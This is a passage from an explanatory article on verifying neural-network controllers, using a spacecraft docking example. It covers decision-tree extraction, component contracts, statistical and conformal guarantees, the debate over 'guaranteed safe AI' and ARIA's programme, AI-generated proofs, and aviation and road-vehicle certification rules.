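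If the network is too complicated, an engineer can train something simpler to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced a well-known method of this kind, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It turns a network into a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is y below 20 m?" that ends in an action:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
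2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree, which will make mistakes and so reach new states, and record what the network would have done there.
4. Add these states to the examples and fit a new tree. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

The method weights each state by the difference between the long-term values of the best and worst actions, so states where a wrong action does more harm count more in the fitting. Suppose that when the deputy is close to its speed limit, braking has a value of 10 and accelerating a value of −90, and that far below the limit the values are 10 and 9.5. The weights are then 100 and 0.5, so the first state counts 200 times as much as the second.

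A tree is much easier to check because each leaf, or endpoint, assigns one fixed action to a box of states. A docking tree with 1,000 leaves would give 1,000 cases for a single step, each with a known thrust and linear motion. The limit calculated earlier for a network with two layers of 256 units was about 3 × 10¹⁶. The tree's cases still multiply with each step, up to a million after two, so a long flight would need a certificate.

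With VIPER, Bastani and colleagues produced decision trees that provably never lose a toy version of the video game Pong and provably keep a pole balanced on a cart. Both tasks are small and have only a few meaningful inputs. A tree that divides each input into ten ranges can need 10,000 leaves for four inputs and a trillion for twelve. With camera images, it would have to test single pixels, which mean little on their own. The proof also covers only the tree, so the tree itself has to fly the spacecraft, without any skill it failed to copy from the original controller.

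### Composing verified parts

Another way to reduce the problem is to divide the system into parts and prove a contract for each. A contract states what a part guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. In the docking task, the sensors might guarantee that the measured distance is within 1 m of the true distance and the measured speed within 0.01 m/s of the true speed. An error of 1 m changes the speed limit by 0.002 m/s. A controller that keeps the measured speed at least 0.012 m/s below the limit for the measured distance therefore stays within the true limit, and its proof does not have to model cameras or radar.

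The drawback is that this approach is conservative. Some starts in the benchmark are only 0.007 m/s below the limit, so the starting region would have to shrink. With probabilistic contracts, the allowed failure rates also add up. If each of ten parts may break its contract in 0.1% of flights, the whole system may fail in up to 1%.

A proof about a network must also fit exactly with the proof about the rest of the system. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities in a larger program and the numbers that a network receives. If a docking network takes distances divided by 100, a proof about the network has to include that division before anyone can use it in a proof about distances in metres. The specification language Vehicle can pass results about a network to Agda, which checks proofs about the rest of the system. Manganaris and colleagues mention recent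 work on contracts between several robots, but write that nobody has yet applied it to learning or verifying policies at the scale that practical robots need.

### Open environments

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend for a machine that works among people. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) calls training a policy first and verifying it afterwards brittle when environments and goals change. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the training data contained none of the forklifts that use it.

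Verification during learning might solve this, since the proof could be updated with each change. But Delgrange notes that existing methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need dynamics that are fully known and differentiable, or fail to scale to large domains. The paper proposes that the robot keep estimating how reliable its model is and treat the shortcut as uncertified until it has more data. This is a research agenda, and it builds partly on guarantees that so far work mainly for small tasks with recorded data.

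A simpler response is to restrict the machine to certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a robotaxi, these might be particular streets, speeds and weather. The proof or test then has to cover only this domain, but the vehicle has to recognise when it is about to leave it. A good map makes this easy for streets, but recognising that fog has become too thick is another perception problem.

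### Statistical and conformal guarantees

Statistical methods need neither a formula for the plant nor access to the network. By the calculation in the first section, n clean runs support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about

3/n

The same rule holds for hours of operation if failures are independent and the rate is constant:

| Failure rate to support | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|
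| 0.3% of runs | 1,000 runs |
| One in a million runs | 3 million runs |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million hours |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is more than 340,000 years, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. A single failure in n hours of testing raises the upper bound on the hourly failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n. A retrained network is a new controller, so strictly the count of test hours starts again after every update, unless the engineer can argue that the old evidence still applies.

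Conformal prediction gives a more informative result from the same runs. Suppose an engineer flies 999 docking approaches and records the smallest speed margin in each. If the next flight comes from the same distribution, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 99% probability that it will be no lower than the tenth-smallest margin recorded. If that was 0.004 m/s, the engineer can predict a margin of at least 0.004 m/s for the next flight. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it applies to a controller with 7 billion parameters as well as to one with 40 hidden units.

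The 99% is an average over possible sets of recorded flights as well as over the next flight, so a prediction based on an unlucky set of 999 flights can hold less than 99% of the time. More importantly, the guarantee requires real flights to resemble the recorded ones. If the probability of any event can differ by up to 5 percentage points between the simulator and reality, a failure rate of at most 0.1% in simulation guarantees only a rate of at most 5.1% in reality. A statistical guarantee also only bounds the risk of failure, so it never establishes that every trace is safe.

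Despite these weaknesses, Manganaris and colleagues expect the field to move in this direction and accept somewhat weaker guarantees in exchange for scale. They consider probabilistic methods the most feasible approach to long tasks in realistic, uncertain environments, although the guarantees may hold only for short periods.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees far beyond robots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The docking proofs fit this definition,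 with the equations of motion as the world model, the speed rule as the specification and the Marabou solver as the verifier.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it need not model the whole world, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting.

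Dickson argues that verifying safety against the most serious threats requires far more detail than anyone can supply. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, about the most researchers could simulate was 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Measuring the starting state is just as hard. A Google team spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that researchers will not obtain strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world in the near term, and that at best they will obtain guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

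One commenter replied that the essay criticises a more ambitious proposal than the real one, which included narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro also argued that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter agreed that this could work for a program's own behaviour, but not for its effects on other systems. Proving that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a description of that database, including its bugs.

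Whether a controller can be verified depends heavily on what its specification covers. The docking speed limit concerns the machine's own motion, and four numbers describe its starting state, so the objections about cells and brains do not apply. Those objections are much stronger for a specification like "This car never injures anyone", which also concerns what other people do.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this agenda since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that, because frontier AI had advanced so quickly, the programme would fund better verification tools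 instead of specialised AI systems to use them.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives the amount moved as £18 million and considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now starts with applications in cybersecurity and plans to move to physical systems as the tools mature. One example is a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller with a joint certificate. The programme ends in 2027, and the thesis lists no verified physical controller among the results so far.

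Starting with software fits Dickson's argument, since a program is already a system of symbols. Ammann gives other reasons: AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous, and in an earlier American programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, finding proofs became much easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a complete proof of that theorem in Lean in under two weeks, generating about six billion tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years.

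OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The specifications came from existing tests that feed random inputs to a program. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, and in the process found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

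Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small program checks every step. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise argues that AI can help produce formal evidence, but that others must be able to inspect it independently. This approach suits certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check, and a language model has already found barrier functions that solvers alone could not confirm. Proofs about compiled code might also close the gap between the network a tool analyses and the program that runs on the controller. But the 123 libraries are ordinary software, so extending such proofs to learned controllers is still only a hope.

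Making proofs easier to produce does not make an unsafe controller safe, because a false statement cannot be proved. It also does not show that the model of the physical system is accurate. A processor's instruction set has an exact written definition that manufacturers design chips to follow, but no such definition exists for a worn thruster or a wet road.

The specification can also be wrong. For Fermat's theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard library, but most controllers have no such reference. If an AI writes the planar docking rule with a slope of 4n instead of 2n, mistakenly using the slope from the three-dimensional version, the speed limit at 100 m becomes 0.611 m/s instead of 0.405 m/s. A proof that the controller obeys this rule could pass every check even though the rule lets the deputy fly 50% too fast.

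Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann expects the same shift, and the ARIA programme funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that has happened. Dickson predicted that AI would not greatly improve the models behind the proofs until too late, and faster proofs do not show whether that prediction is right.

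### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators already accept formal proofs in place of some tests for conventional software, under DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software. But the main standard expects engineers to trace code back to requirements, and the individual weights in a neural network don't correspond to requirements. For large passenger aircraft, regulators also want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this for a learned controller through testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which is more than any realistic test programme could provide.

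The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in 2024. The agency asks developers to define the operational design domain, control the quality of the training data, show that the network works on data it was not trained on, and verify the final network on its hardware. The network has to stay fixed after approval. The guidance covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and it leaves reinforcement learning for later. Both limits would exclude a docking controller that is trained by reinforcement learning and acts alone. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications for AI.

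Rules for road vehicles rely more on tests and audits. A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on incidents after approval. It includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Supporting that target by statistics alone would take 30 million hours of operation without a death. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the federal government does not approve driving software in advance.

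A proof about a learned component usually becomes part of a safety case, a structured argument that links each hazard to evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe one for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. The vehicle's developers verified some aspects of the closed loop and the networks that interpret sonar images, and combined these results with simulations, fault handling and monitoring during the mission. Another team used hazard analysis, laboratory experiments and simulation to argue that a drone that inspects mines can return and land safely after losing its signal.
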